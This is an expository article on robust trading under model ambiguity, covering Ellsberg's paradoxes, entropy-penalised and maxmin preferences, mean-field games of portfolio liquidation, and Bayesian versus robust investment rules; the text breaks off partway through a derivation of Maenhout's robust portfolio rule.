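# Trading under model ambiguity: robust strategies for one trader and in mean-field games

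## Uncertain models, trading problems and games with very many players

Trading under model ambiguity means buying and selling an asset without fully trusting any single probability model of its price. In the standard example, a trader must sell a large holding by a deadline, say 100,000 shares worth about $50 each within a day. If she sells fast, her own orders push the price down, but selling slowly gives the price more time to move, and she does not know its drift, the average rate at which it rises or falls.

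Past prices give only a rough estimate of the drift. The natural estimate over T days is the total price change divided by T, and its standard error is σ/√T, where σ is the volatility (the typical size of a day's random movement). Recording the price every second instead of every day does not shrink that error, because only the first and last prices enter the estimate. If the typical random movement is about $1 a day, 100 days of data leave a standard error of 10 cents a day. A downward drift of that size would cost her about $5,000 on a sale spread evenly over the day, and she would struggle to tell it from no drift. *Algorithmic Trading with Model Uncertainty* (Cartea, Donnelly and Jaimungal, 2017) starts from the same shortage of data and adds that some of the people she trades with process information faster than she can.

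She might take a Bayesian approach, putting probabilities on the possible drifts, updating them as prices arrive and maximising her expected utility. Or she might look for a strategy that does tolerably well under every plausible drift. The best-known reason to take the second approach seriously, though it can look timid, comes from a pair of questions about coloured balls.

### Risk and ambiguity

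Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described choices that many reasonable people make and that no assignment of probabilities can explain. In the simpler case, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls, each red or black, in an undisclosed proportion. A bet pays $100 if the ball drawn has the chosen colour and nothing otherwise. Most of the people Ellsberg asked preferred to bet on the known urn, whether the chosen colour was red or black.

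Suppose such a person assigned a probability p to drawing red from the unknown urn. Her first choice means that p is below one half, and her second means that 1 − p is also below one half, which is impossible.

The other case needs only one urn, with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the remaining 60 are black or yellow in unknown numbers. People tend to prefer a bet on red to a bet on black. But they also tend to prefer a bet on "black or yellow", which has exactly 60 winning balls, to a bet on "red or yellow". The second pair of bets is the first pair with a prize for yellow added to both, so this switch violates an axiom of Leonard Savage's theory of expected utility with personal probabilities, which was then the dominant account of rational choice. Under that axiom, a payoff that two options share should not affect the choice between them.

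These were hypothetical questions, put largely to seminar audiences, so "most" is an impression rather than a measured frequency. Ellsberg cared more about whether people would keep their choices after seeing that they conflicted with the axioms. Some economists never violated the axioms. Others did and stood by their choices, including Savage when Ellsberg tested him. A minority preferred the unknown urn, and Ellsberg thought them no less reasonable than the rest.

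Dislike of risk cannot account for the pattern. Every bet pays $100 or nothing, so a person who assigned definite probabilities would take the bet with the better chance of winning, however much she disliked risk. Risk here means uncertainty with known probabilities, as with the 50–50 urn, while ambiguity means uncertainty about which probabilities are right. Ellsberg described the cautious majority as acting as if bad outcomes were somewhat likelier than their best estimates imply, though they do not actually expect the worst. A seller who is cautious in this way plans for a drift somewhat below her best guess, and decision theorists have since proposed several formal criteria that specify how far below.

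### The reference model and the cost of trading

Her best guess takes the form of a reference model, written P. The usual choice for short horizons is

dS = α dt + σ dW

where S is the price, α the drift, σ the volatility and W a Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. Over a short interval dt the price moves by α dt plus a random amount with mean zero and variance σ² dt. Nothing in the equation stops the price from going below zero, which would be a poor feature in a model of the next ten years. Almgren and Chriss (1999), in *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*, defend it for the trading day on the ground that total price changes are then small, so it hardly matters whether the random movements scale with the price.

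The trader holds q units and trades at rate ν, so dq = ν dt, with ν negative while she sells. Almgren and Chriss distinguish two effects of her trading on the price. Temporary impact comes from a brief shortage of buyers, which gives her a worse price on the units she is selling at that moment, and then the market recovers. Permanent impact is a change in the equilibrium price that lasts at least as long as her sale, because other participants notice the selling and lower their bids. In the simplest version, both effects are proportional to her trading rate. The price S follows dS = (α + λν) dt + σ dW, and she receives S + kν per unit, which is less than S when ν is negative.

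Suppose, for illustration, that k is one dollar per million shares a day. Selling the 100,000 shares evenly over the day then costs 10 cents a share in temporary impact, or $10,000. Selling them in half a day doubles this cost to $20,000. The permanent impact costs the same on both schedules. The faster schedule reduces her exposure to the drift, since on average she holds half as many shares over the day. At a drift of minus 10 cents a day, this saves only $2,500, less than the extra $10,000 in impact. At minus 50 cents, it saves $12,500, so the faster schedule is better. Her choice therefore depends on the drift α, the number she knows least about.

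Almgren and Chriss leave the drift out of their basic model, and interpret this as assuming that the trader has no information about the direction of the price. But setting α = 0 is a definite belief, like treating the undisclosed urn as 50–50, and Ellsberg's point was that such a belief differs from having no information. Almgren and Chriss's practical defence is that, when impact is linear, the extra profit from exploiting a known drift does not grow with the size of the order, so it is a small percentage for a large order. But they assume the drift is known, so their calculation does not cover a trader who fears a falling price while she holds shares and a rising one if she has sold short.

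### Measuring how far apart two models are

To take rival models seriously without taking all of them equally seriously, the trader needs a measure of distance from P. The usual one is relative entropy,

H(Q|P) = E^Q[ln(dQ/dP)]

where Q is the rival model and dQ/dP is the likelihood ratio, that is, how many times more probable Q makes an outcome than P does. The expectation is an average under Q. For a single draw from an urn, let P be the 50–50 mixture and Q a mixture with 60 red balls. Then H = 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8, about 0.020. If Q is an urn with only red balls, H rises to ln 2, about 0.69. Relative entropy is zero only when the two models agree, and it is infinite if Q allows something that P rules out. It is not symmetric, so "distance" is a loose word for it.

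For price paths the likelihood ratio comes from Girsanov's theorem, the standard result on changes of probability measure for Brownian motion. To replace the drift α by another constant η, put θ = (η − α)/σ and reweight each path up to time T by

dQ/dP = exp(θW_T − ½θ²T).

The formula changes the weights on the paths but leaves the paths themselves unchanged. If η is below α, θ is negative, and the formula puts more weight on paths along which W fell and less on paths along which it rose. Under the new weights, the price S behaves as a Brownian motion with drift η and the same volatility σ. Averaging the logarithm under these weights gives the entropy of the shift, T(η − α)²/(2σ²). Cartea and colleagues let η vary over time, so an expected integral replaces the product with T. They also divide the entropy by the strength of ambiguity aversion ψ before adding it to the trader's objective.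 When ψ is near zero, this penalty effectively rules out every rival model.

If σ is $1 and the drift is minus 10 cents instead of zero, one day's entropy is 0.005. About four days of prices therefore provide as much evidence about the drift as a single draw provides about whether an urn has 50 or 60 red balls. Because the entropy has σ² in its denominator, the rival model is closer to P in a noisier market, and the same error in the drift is harder to detect.

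Reweighting the price paths cannot change the volatility σ, because a continuous record of the price determines σ exactly through the sum of its squared small movements. The relative entropy between two models with different volatilities is therefore infinite. A trader who measures doubt by relative entropy can doubt her drift, but she is treating her volatility as certain. Real traders do not know their volatility exactly, but they know it far better than their drift, so this is a tolerable starting assumption.

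### One decision at a time

A selling schedule is a path of trading rates, and there are too many paths to compare one by one. Dynamic programming lets the trader choose her rate one instant at a time, assuming she will act optimally from the next instant onward. Let V be the most money she can expect to end with, given the time t, her cash x, the price S and her inventory q. It helps to write V = x + qS + v(t, q), which is her cash, plus her shares valued at the current price, plus a correction v for what she can expect to gain or lose on those shares before she finishes trading.

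Cardaliaguet and Lehalle (2016), in *Mean Field Game of Controls and An Application To Trade Crowding*, set out the resulting Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation for a seller in a crowded market who also pays a running penalty for holding inventory. Without the penalty, and with only her own impact on the price, it becomes

0 = ∂v/∂t + αq + max over ν of { ν(∂v/∂q + λq) − kν² }.

The term αq is what the drift earns or costs her per unit of time on her remaining shares. Inside the braces, kν² is the cost of trading fast, λqν is the value her remaining shares lose because of her selling, and ν ∂v/∂q is the change in v as her inventory shrinks. At the best rate, these terms and ∂v/∂t cancel. A condition at the deadline, such as v = −Aq² for the cost of selling all the remaining shares at once, determines the solution, which is calculated backward from that time.

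Volatility has dropped out of the equation because this trader cares only about expected money. If she were risk-averse, it would reappear in a penalty that grows with q². The drift α remains, so she must choose a value for it before she can use the equation.

### From one trader to a crowd

Part of the drift comes from other traders' orders. Cardaliaguet and Lehalle observe that what a trading desk models as random "market dynamics" is really the combined trading of many asset managers who use similar methods. They mention robust control, in which the trader plans against an imaginary adversary, as one way to handle doubts about those dynamics, but they model the other traders instead. If μ is the average trading rate of the population, permanent impact adds λμ to the drift every trader faces. A seller therefore gets worse prices when the population is selling on average and better prices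 when it is buying.

Each trader's best schedule now depends on the schedules of the others. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only her own. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, a player can gain at most ε by doing so. With thousands of traders, an exact equilibrium is of little practical use because, as Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006) point out in *Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games*, the standard approach requires each player to know the state and characteristics of every other player.

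They also saw the way out. In a large population any one player has a negligible influence on any other, while the mass of players has a large influence on each. A mean-field game uses this to replace the crowd with a single path:

1. Guess the population path μ, here the average trading rate at every moment up to T.
2. Treat that path as given and solve one trader's control problem against it, on the footing that she is too small to alter it. Call her best response ν*(μ).
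3. Suppose everyone responds in this way, and average their trading rates. The guess is a mean-field equilibrium if the average reproduces it, μ_t = E[ν*_t(μ)] at every time t.

*A Mean Field Game of Optimal Portfolio Liquidation* (Fu, Graewe and colleagues, 2019) gives the definition in these three steps. In its model all traders watch the same random price, so the path μ can be random, and the average in the last step is conditional on what everyone has seen. Here μ describes the traders' actions, hence the phrase "game of controls" in Cardaliaguet and Lehalle's title. In most mean-field games it describes the players' states, which for traders would be their inventories.

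The last step is a fixed-point problem, which may have no solution, as a simple example with single numbers in place of paths shows. Suppose each player's best choice is 10 plus half the average choice. If everyone expects an average of 0, everyone picks 10, and if everyone expects 10, everyone picks 15. The actual average matches the expected one only when everyone expects 20. If the best choice is instead 10 plus the whole average, the actual average is always 10 higher than expected, so there is no solution. Theorems in the field therefore often limit how strongly the players affect one another, and Fu and colleagues need a condition of that kind to prove that their game has exactly one equilibrium. Paths add a further difficulty because the trader's equation runs backward from the deadline, while the population's inventories evolve forward from their starting values, and each calculation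 needs the result of the other.

A mean-field game, which idealises the market as an infinite crowd, can approximate a real market of, say, 1,000 traders. One trader who sells an extra 1,000 shares a day changes the average rate by only one share a day, so she loses little by treating the average as fixed. Fu and colleagues prove a version of this for traders who share the same cost structure. If each of N traders uses the mean-field strategy, the result is an ε-Nash equilibrium once N is large enough. In work before *Mean field games* (2007), Lasry and Lions had gone in the opposite direction, starting from Nash equilibria among N players and deriving the mean-field equations as N goes to infinity. In the 2007 paper, they took the name "mean field" from statistical physics, where a particle responds to the average effect of all the others.

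The two groups arrived at the idea independently and at about the same time. Huang and colleagues called their version the Nash certainty equivalence principle. As in the second and third steps, each strategy must be a best response to the mass effect, and together the strategies must produce that effect. Economists had studied related "anonymous" games before either group. According to Fu and colleagues, that work began with Jovanovic and Rosenthal.

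All of these constructions assume that the players trust their model. If they doubt the drift, the second step changes, because each trader must choose a response without being sure of α. The third step then requires a choice between taking the average under P and taking it under the traders' worst-case model.

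## How an ambiguity-averse trader ranks strategies

Suppose a trader can take a bet that wins $100 if the price rises tomorrow and loses $100 if it falls. One of her models puts the probability of a rise at 0.4 and another puts it at 0.7, and she finds the two equally plausible. Decision theorists have proposed several ways of combining the two models into a single value for the bet, and those below give values from −$35 to +$10. To keep risk aversion out of the comparison, assume her utility is linear in dollars, u(X) = X, so a $100 bet on a fair coin is worth nothing to her.

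### The average model and the worst model

A Bayesian trader gives each model m a prior weight π(m) and values a payoff X at

V(X) = Σ π(m) E^m[u(X)].

The bet is worth −20 under one model and +40 under the other. She gives each model a weight of 1/2, so she values the bet at +10 and takes it. For a single bet, only her average probability of winning matters, and she would act the same if she were certain it was 0.55. Her doubt matters once she can learn. After one win, Bayes' rule raises the weight on the optimistic model from 1/2 to 7/11, and a second identical bet is worth about +18.

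Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) dropped the weights and kept only a set C of plausible models:

V(X) = min over Q in C of E^Q[u(X)].

Under this criterion, maxmin expected utility, the bet is worth −20 if C contains every winning probability from 0.4 to 0.7. The opposite bet, on a fall, is worth −40 because its worst model puts the probability of a rise at 0.7. A maxmin trader therefore takes neither bet, whereas a Bayesian with linear utility always wants one of them unless her average probability of a rise is exactly one half. The value of each bet depends on only one endpoint of C. For the bet on a rise, moving the upper endpoint from 0.7 to 0.9 changes nothing, while moving the lower endpoint from 0.4 to 0.35 reduces the value to −30.

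*Objective and Subjective Rationality* gives maxmin a milder reading than plain pessimism. It calls a choice "objectively rational" if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every model in C. Taking the bet fails this test under the 0.4 model, and refusing it fails under the 0.7 model. The trader must still choose, and maxmin is a rule for deciding in such cases. The paper calls a choice made this way "subjectively rational".

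### Charging Nature for distance

The sharp edge of C is awkward for a trader who doubts her drift, since no particular value of the drift marks the point where models stop being plausible. Hansen and Sargent (2001), two macroeconomists who drew on robust control, let in every model but made the distant ones expensive:

V(X) = min over Q of { E^Q[u(X)] + H(Q|P)/ψ }.

Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, describes this multiplier criterion as a game. The trader picks a strategy, and then Nature picks the model Q that minimises her expected utility plus a penalty that grows with the relative entropy of Q from her reference model P. As ψ goes to zero, the trader maximises expected utility under P. Strzalecki and many others write θ for 1/ψ, so a high θ means high trust in P.

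If P is the model with a winning probability of 0.55, then at ψ = 0.01 Nature lowers that probability to about 0.14. The expected payoff is then −71.6, the penalty adds 36.2, and the bet is worth about −35. At ψ = 0.001, Nature lowers the probability only to about 0.50. The expected payoff is then close to zero and the penalty is close to 5, so the bet is worth about +5.

The value of −35 is below the maxmin value of −20 because nothing confines Nature to the range from 0.4 to 0.7, and at ψ = 0.01 it goes far outside. For a bet of this size, ψ = 0.01 is a very strong aversion. For a one-dollar bet the same ψ hardly matters, and the value is about 9.5 cents, compared with 10 for a Bayesian. Relative entropy has no units, so ψ must be in units of one over dollars, and the caution it produces grows with the stakes. (Models of investors with changing wealth often rescale the penalty for this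 reason.) A maxmin trader values the one-dollar bet at −20 cents, exactly a hundredth of −20 dollars, and refuses the bet at every size.

Nature's problem has an explicit solution. With linear utility,

inf over Q of { E^Q[X] + H(Q|P)/ψ } = −(1/ψ) ln E^P[exp(−ψX)],

provided the expectation on the right is finite. The proof takes a few lines:

1. Let Z = E^P[exp(−ψX)], and define a model Q* by dQ*/dP = exp(−ψX)/Z. Compared with P, it puts more weight on outcomes where X is low. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one.
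2. Take any Q with finite entropy. Writing ln(dQ/dQ*) as ln(dQ/dP) − ln(dQ*/dP) and averaging under Q gives H(Q|Q*) = H(Q|P) + ψE^Q[X] + ln Z.
3. Divide by ψ and rearrange: E^Q[X] + H(Q|P)/ψ = −(1/ψ) ln Z + H(Q|Q*)/ψ.
4. The left side is what Nature wants to minimise. On the right, only H(Q|Q*) depends on Q, and it is zero when Q = Q* and positive otherwise. So Q* is the worst-case model, and the minimum is −(1/ψ) ln Z.

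For the bet at ψ = 0.01, Z is 0.55e⁻¹ + 0.45e, or about 1.426, and −100 ln 1.426 is about −35, as before. The formula replaces a search over all models with one expectation under P, which is much of why relative entropy is such a popular penalty.

### Telling doubt from dislike of risk

The right-hand side of the formula is older than the idea of ambiguity-averse traders. In QuantEcon's online lecture *Risk and Model Uncertainty*, it appears as the "risk-sensitivity operator" of Jacobson (1973) and Whittle (1981). It is also the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that a trader would accept in place of the gamble, if she trusts P completely and has the utility function −exp(−γX), with γ = ψ. So a trader with linear utility who fears that P is wrong ranks all strategies exactly as this risk-averse trader does.

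Suppose the trader holds 1,000 shares for one day, with σ equal to $1, zero drift under P, and ψ equal to 0.0001 per dollar. Her profit is normally distributed with a standard deviation of $1,000. For a normal distribution, the formula gives the mean minus ψ/2 times the variance, which here is −$50. On the ambiguity account, Nature chooses a drift of minus 10 cents, which lowers her expected profit by $100. The penalty adds back $50, which is the entropy of 0.005 from the earlier example divided by ψ. On the risk account, the drift stays at zero and she deducts $50 for the spread of outcomes.

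Records of her trades cannot show whether the trader is ambiguity-averse or risk-averse, but a bet with known odds could. Suppose she is offered the same $100 bet on a draw from an urn in which 55 of the 100 balls win. The ambiguity-averse trader has no reason to doubt the urn's odds, so she values this bet at +10 while valuing the bet on the price at −35 (with ψ = 0.01). The risk-averse trader with γ = 0.01 values both at −35. Strzalecki makes the general point that the multiplier criterion, unlike expected utility, allows different attitudes to objective lotteries, whose probabilities are given, and subjective acts, whose payoffs depend on events without given probabilities.

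The same separation reproduces Ellsberg's two-urn choices. Suppose P assigns equal probability to the two colours in the undisclosed urn. At ψ = 0.01, a bet on either colour that pays $100 or nothing is then worth about $38, while the same bet on the urn known to be 50–50 is worth $50.

The ambiguity in a trading model depends on an interpretation that market data alone can hardly test, because stock exchanges do not offer bets with known odds. The interpretation still affects which values of ψ are sensible. Ten more years of reliable data would give a trader good reason to lower her ψ, but no reason to change her risk aversion.

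### A wider family of penalties

Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006) allowed almost any penalty in place of relative entropy:

V(X) = min over Q of { E^Q[u(X)] + c(Q) }.

The penalty c must be convex, satisfy a mild continuity condition and equal zero for at least one model. Preferences with such a penalty are called variational preferences, and most of the criteria above are special cases. If c is zero at P and infinite elsewhere, the trader maximises expected utility. If c is zero on the set C and infinite outside it, she uses maxmin, and c(Q) = H(Q|P)/ψ gives the multiplier criterion. The last two can be combined, for example by applying the entropy penalty with ψ = 0.01 to probabilities from 0.4 to 0.7 and an infinite penalty outside that range. The sum of expected payoff and penalty is then lowest at 0.4, where the expected payoff is −20 and the penalty is about 4.5, so the bet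 is worth about −15.5.

Strzalecki sets out the axioms behind this family. The axiom that expresses ambiguity aversion is about hedging. If a person is indifferent between two options, she likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one. Someone who is indifferent between red and black in Ellsberg's undisclosed urn should therefore be willing to let a fair coin choose her colour, which gives her a known even chance. Another axiom implies that adding the same sure amount to two options never reverses their ranking. Maxmin traders also keep their ranking when all the stakes change in proportion, but other traders with variational preferences may not. For example, the multiplier trader refused the $100 bet but accepted the one-dollar bet.

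Strzalecki's main theorem is that the multiplier preferences are the members of the family that obey the sure-thing principle, the axiom of Savage's that Ellsberg's one-urn choices violate. This is rather surprising, because the axiom does not involve entropy. An uncomfortable consequence is that, if the states of the world are the three colours, a multiplier trader who prefers "red" to "black" must also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". She therefore cannot make Ellsberg's choices within this urn, although she can make his choices between two urns.

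Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005) took a different route and brought the prior back. Their smooth ambiguity criterion is

V(X) = Σ π(m) φ(E^m[u(X)]),

where φ is an increasing function. If φ is a straight line, the trader is a Bayesian. If it is concave, she dislikes spread in the expected values across models, much as a risk-averse person dislikes spread in payoffs. For the bet, the expected values are −20 and +40. With φ(x) = −exp(−x/20), the certainty equivalent is −20 ln(½e + ½e⁻²), about −7. With the gentler φ(x) = −exp(−x/100), it is about +6.

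If the winning probabilities are 0.5 and 0.6 instead of 0.4 and 0.7, the average is still 0.55 and the Bayesian still values the bet at +10, but the smooth trader with the stronger aversion values it at nearly +8 instead of −7. Mukerji, Ozsoylev and Tallon (2018), in *Trading ambiguity*, apply the criterion to investors who do not know the mean returns of their assets, and they use this dislike of spread to define ambiguity aversion. They also note that, in the limit of maximal aversion, an investor considers only the lowest expected utility, as under maxmin.

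The entropy formula implies that a trader with an exponential φ behaves as if Nature could change the weights on her models, subject to an entropy penalty, but could not add new models. In the bet with φ(x) = −exp(−x/20), Nature moves the weight on the 0.4 model from one half to about 95 per cent. Because Nature cannot add models, the smooth value can never fall below −20, whereas the multiplier value can.

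Pozzi (2025), in *Certainty Crises, Ambiguity Aversion and Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, prefers the smooth criterion because it separates how much ambiguity a person perceives (π) from how much she minds it (φ). The multiplier criterion uses ψ for both. However, the smooth criterion requires a prior over models, and a person who doubts her models may well doubt her prior too.

### Plans that survive new information

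A trader who sells through the day can re-rank her strategies at every new price. Dynamic programming assumes that she is dynamically consistent, meaning that the plan she chose in the morning will still look best to her at noon. Ambiguity-averse traders may lack this property, which Bayesians have automatically.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, use an example with an urn like Ellsberg's 90-ball urn. With Ellsberg's numbers and colours, a maxmin trader's set C contains every model in which red has probability 1/3 and black has any probability from 0 to 2/3. She receives $10 if the ball is yellow. If it isn't yellow, she learns this and then bets $10 on red or black.

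Before she hears anything about the ball, a plan to bet on black wins if the ball is black or yellow. This has probability 2/3 whatever the proportions, so the plan is worth $6.67. A plan to bet on red wins if the ball is red or yellow, and is worth only $3.33 because there may be no yellow balls. So she plans to bet on black. Then she hears that the ball is not yellow, and updates each model in C by Bayes' rule. The probability of red now lies between 1/3 and 1, and that of black between 0 and 2/3. In the worst case, a bet on red is worth $3.33 and a bet on black is worth nothing, so she switches to red. The prize on yellow had protected her against a shortage of black balls, but she now knows she can't win it.

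Epstein and Schneider (2003) found a condition on C that rules out such reversals when the trader updates every model in this way. C must be rectangular, which means that if she combines the probability of the news from one model in C with the probabilities after the news from another, the result must also belong to C. The set of models for the urn is not rectangular. The model with no black balls gives "not yellow" a probability of 1/3, and the model with no yellow balls gives red a probability of 1/3 given "not yellow". Combining these gives red a probability of 1/9, which no model in C does, because the trader knows that the probability of red is 1/3.

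She could make her plans consistent by adding all such combinations to C. But the probability of red would then range from 1/9 to 1, so a bet on "black or yellow" would be worth nothing in the worst case, and she would plan to bet on red from the start. She would no longer make Ellsberg's choice, and C would no longer reflect the known proportion of red balls in the urn.

For a price path, the condition is much less restrictive. Chen and Epstein (2002) put a limit κ on the drift distortion at every instant in continuous time, |θ_t| ≤ κ, where θ = (η − α)/σ as in the likelihood ratio for a changed drift. The drift can then take any value between α − κσ and α + κσ, and it can change at any time. A model that switches from one permitted drift to another at noon also satisfies the limit, so the set of models is rectangular. If σ is $1 and κ is 0.1, a trader who owns shares plans for a drift 10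 cents a day below her estimate, and one who is short plans for a drift 10 cents above it. If a trader goes from long to short during the day, her worst-case drift moves from below her estimate to above it when her position crosses zero.

Hansen and Sargent also considered a limit on the total relative entropy over the day, but the set of models it permits is not rectangular. One permitted model might reach the limit through distortions before noon, and another through distortions after noon. A model that combines the two distortions exceeds the limit.

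The multiplier criterion avoids the difficulty by charging for entropy instead of capping it. If V_t is the value the trader will assign to her position at time t, then, by the entropy formula, her value now is

V_0 = −(1/ψ) ln E^P[exp(−ψV_t)],

so the best plan for the whole day is also best from noon onwards. This is the consistency of an expected-utility maximiser with exponential utility, whose rankings she shares. What she gives up for it is the ability to make Ellsberg's one-urn choices, and for someone with an order to execute that is probably a small loss.

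### Is it irrational to be ambiguity-averse?

In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein see the reversals as a reason to reject the whole approach. The paper appeared in *Economics and Philosophy*, which also published replies to it. They use Gilboa and Schmeidler's test of rationality, which asks whether a person would stand by her choices after someone explained the consequences. Ellsberg's subjects often did stand by theirs, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that the subjects would be embarrassed if they saw what the same attitude leads to over time.

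Consider the urn again, but suppose the trader must pay a fee in advance to receive $10 if the ball is yellow. If the fee is $3, the maxmin trader pays it and plans to bet on black, because $6.67 − $3 is more than the $3.33 she could get by keeping her money and betting on red. If the fee is $4, she does not pay, and plans to bet on red. If she carries out her plans, then after learning that the ball is not yellow, she bets on black if she has paid and on red if she has not, even though she faces the same two bets with the same information in both cases. Her choice therefore depends on a sunk cost, which economics students are taught to ignore.

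If she lacks the discipline and does not foresee her change of mind, she may pay a small extra charge for the plan worth $6.67, switch to red, and end up with "red or yellow" minus the charge when she could have had "red or yellow" for free. If she does foresee it, she would pay up to $3.33 not to learn whether the ball is yellow. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare her to a statistician who refuses to look at data.

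Hanany and Klibanoff had proposed solving this by having the trader update only the models that support her original plan. With the $3 fee, she would discard every model with fewer than 15 black balls. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reply that beliefs should change because of facts, and that no fact about the urn is evidence against those models.

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, accepts nearly all of these examples and denies that they are embarrassing. A theory can have any two of three things: complete freedom in describing attitudes to ambiguity, dynamic consistency, and choices that depend only on what can still happen. Giving up one of them is a trade-off, and in his view a critic who dislikes the result is expressing a taste. (He does agree that ending up with a strictly worse payoff for no reason is irrational, so he has no sympathy for the trader who fails to foresee her own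 reversal.)

His answer on information is the most persuasive. Learning that the ball is not yellow also exposes the trader to her later self, who will bet on red, so she may refuse to listen only because she wants to bind herself. He alters the example so that, without the news, she must choose between a bet on "red or yellow", worth $3.33, and a bet on "black" alone, worth nothing. With the news and the ability to commit, she can bet on black if the ball is not yellow and collect on yellow if it is. This plan is worth $6.67, so the information is valuable to her. Without commitment she will switch to red, and the value of the information falls to zero. Traders can commit, for example by handing an order to an algorithm with a fixed schedule, but a desk that watches prices all day cannot choose to remain uninformed.

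Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, argue against the alternative instead. They ask for the probability that all cydophines are abordites, two words the reader does not know. Any number satisfies Savage's axioms, but a person who picked 72.3 per cent and acted on it would be pretending to have knowledge she lacks. In their more serious example, a health official must decide on a vaccine that prevents some deaths and causes others at unknown rates, and she could hardly defend her decision to bereaved parents with a number she had made up. They argue that rationality includes having reasons for one's beliefs as well as making consistent choices, and that when the two conflict, there may be no perfectly rational option. A trader's position is less extreme because she has some data on the drift, though not enough. Her prior would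 be partly informed and partly invented, and their objection applies to the invented part.

Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, concedes more to the critics. He agrees that theories of ambiguity aversion have not shown Ellsberg's choices to be rational, and proposes that a person with several reasonable priors should leave some options unranked and look for a robust choice. His example is a version of Pascal's wager with many jealous gods. Each faith yields +9 if its god exists, −11 if another does and −1 if none does, while a secular life yields −10 if some god exists and 0 if none does. Taken alone, each faith looks attractive, but the evidence is the same for every faith, so settling on one is no better than drawing lots. With m faiths, drawing lots averages −11 + 20/m if some god exists, which is worse than a secular life once there are more than 20 faiths. It is also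 worse if no god exists. A robust choice can therefore depend on which other options are available, which violates standard theories of rational choice. If choices must be consistent across menus, Nehring finds that something close to maxmin returns, which he regards as a "semi-rational" response.

The sunk-cost and information examples apply only to a trader who violates the sure-thing principle, as the maxmin trader does. A multiplier trader with a fixed P and ψ satisfies it when all her uncertainty concerns prices, so she ignores the fee and keeps to her plan. The critics can still question her caution, which they explain as a misapplied habit. In ordinary life, people who offer bets tend to know something about the odds or can influence them, so it is good to be wary, and Ellsberg's subjects carried this habit over to an urn that nobody was manipulating. Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept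 that caution is sensible where someone better informed may act against you, and would model that situation as a game with a real opponent. Traders in financial markets often face this situation, since the buyer of a trader's shares may know why the price is about to rise. Caution is therefore less of a mistake for a trader than it is at the urn, although an imaginary Nature penalized for relative entropy is at best a crude stand-in for that buyer.

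## Bayesian and robust investors facing an unknown return

An investor chooses what fraction π of her wealth to hold in one stock over T = 10 years, with the rest in cash. She estimates that the stock earns m = 5% a year more than cash, with a volatility σ of 20%. Her orders are too small to move the price, and she cares only about her own final wealth W. Her utility is W^(1−γ)/(1−γ), with risk aversion γ = 3. The rules below set π anywhere from 42% to zero, depending on how she treats her doubts about the 5%.

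If she has no doubts, the problem is easy. With a fixed π, the logarithm of her final wealth is normally distributed, and the plan is worth as much to her as a sure annual return above cash of

πm − ½γσ²π².

The first term is the extra return she expects and the second is a penalty for risk. The best fraction is π = m/(γσ²), which Merton derived in 1969. Here it gives 0.05/0.12, or 42%, and the plan is worth about one percentage point a year more to her than holding only cash. The rule doesn't depend on her wealth or her horizon, so she keeps 42% of her wealth in stock throughout, selling some after a rise and buying some after a fall.

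### The Bayesian's hedge

Suppose instead that she has a normal prior for the excess return, with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 2%, so its variance v is 0.0004. This is a confident prior, because an estimate from prices alone has a standard error of σ/√t and would need a century of data to be as precise.

If she had to fix π for the whole ten years, her doubt about the mean would add π²vT² to the variance of her log wealth. Good and bad years partly cancel, but an error in the mean repeats itself every year, which is why T enters squared. The equivalent sure return falls to

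πm − ½γσ²π² − ½(γ − 1)vTπ²,

and the best fraction is

π = m/(γσ² + (γ − 1)vT),

which is 0.05/0.128, or about 39%. Bismuth, Guéant and Pu (2016), in *Portfolio choice, portfolio liquidation, and portfolio transition under drift uncertainty*, let the investor revise π continuously as she learns, and her first position is the same.

In their version, the reduction from 42% to 39% is a hedge. A fall in the stock hurts the investor twice, because she loses money and also lowers her estimate of m, which makes the remaining years look less profitable. Holding less stock leaves her with more money if the news about m is bad. Bismuth and colleagues call this the learning-anticipation effect. An investor who put her latest estimate into Merton's rule would miss it, because she would not account for what she will learn later.

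As data arrive, the estimate and its variance become

m_t = (σ²m + vR_t)/(σ² + vt) and v_t = σ²v/(σ² + vt),

where R_t is the total excess return so far. She puts these into the same formula, with T − t years left. If the stock earns exactly 5% a year over cash, her holding creeps up from 39% to 40% after five years and reaches 42% at the end, when there is nothing left to learn. If it loses 5% a year for five years, her estimate falls only to 4.5% and her holding to 37%. With a prior standard deviation of 6%, roughly what 11 years of prices would give her, she starts at 26%, and the same five bad years bring her down to 13%.

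The direction of the hedge depends on γ. With γ = 1, which is log utility, the extra term vanishes and she does use her latest estimate in Merton's rule. With γ below 1 she holds more than Merton's rule, because she cares more about being rich when opportunities turn out to be good. Bayesian learning therefore doesn't guarantee caution. At γ = ½ and a prior standard deviation of 6%, the denominator reaches zero at a horizon of about 11 years, and she wants to borrow without limit. This happens partly because the normal prior allows arbitrarily high returns. But even when the prior has a highest possible return, *Extremal Behavior of Long-Term Investors with Power Utility* (2017) proves that an investor with γ below 1 and a very long horizon invests almost as if that return were certain, however improbable she thinks it is.

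### A penalty for pessimism

An ambiguity-averse investor with the same 5% estimate, m, supposes that Nature can lower it to m − d but incurs a penalty for doing so. In *Robust portfolio rules and asset pricing*, Maenhout (2004) found a rule for this investor that is as simple as Merton's. The derivation below leaves out consumption and the interest on cash.

1. Lowering the return by d produces relative entropy at the rate d²/(2σ²) a year. Let Nature pay a price p for each unit of entropy.
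2. If V(t, W) is the value of having wealth W at time t, the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation is 0 = ∂V/∂t + max over π, min over d of { π(m − d)W ∂V/∂W + ½π²σ²W² ∂²V/∂W² + pd²/(2σ²) }.
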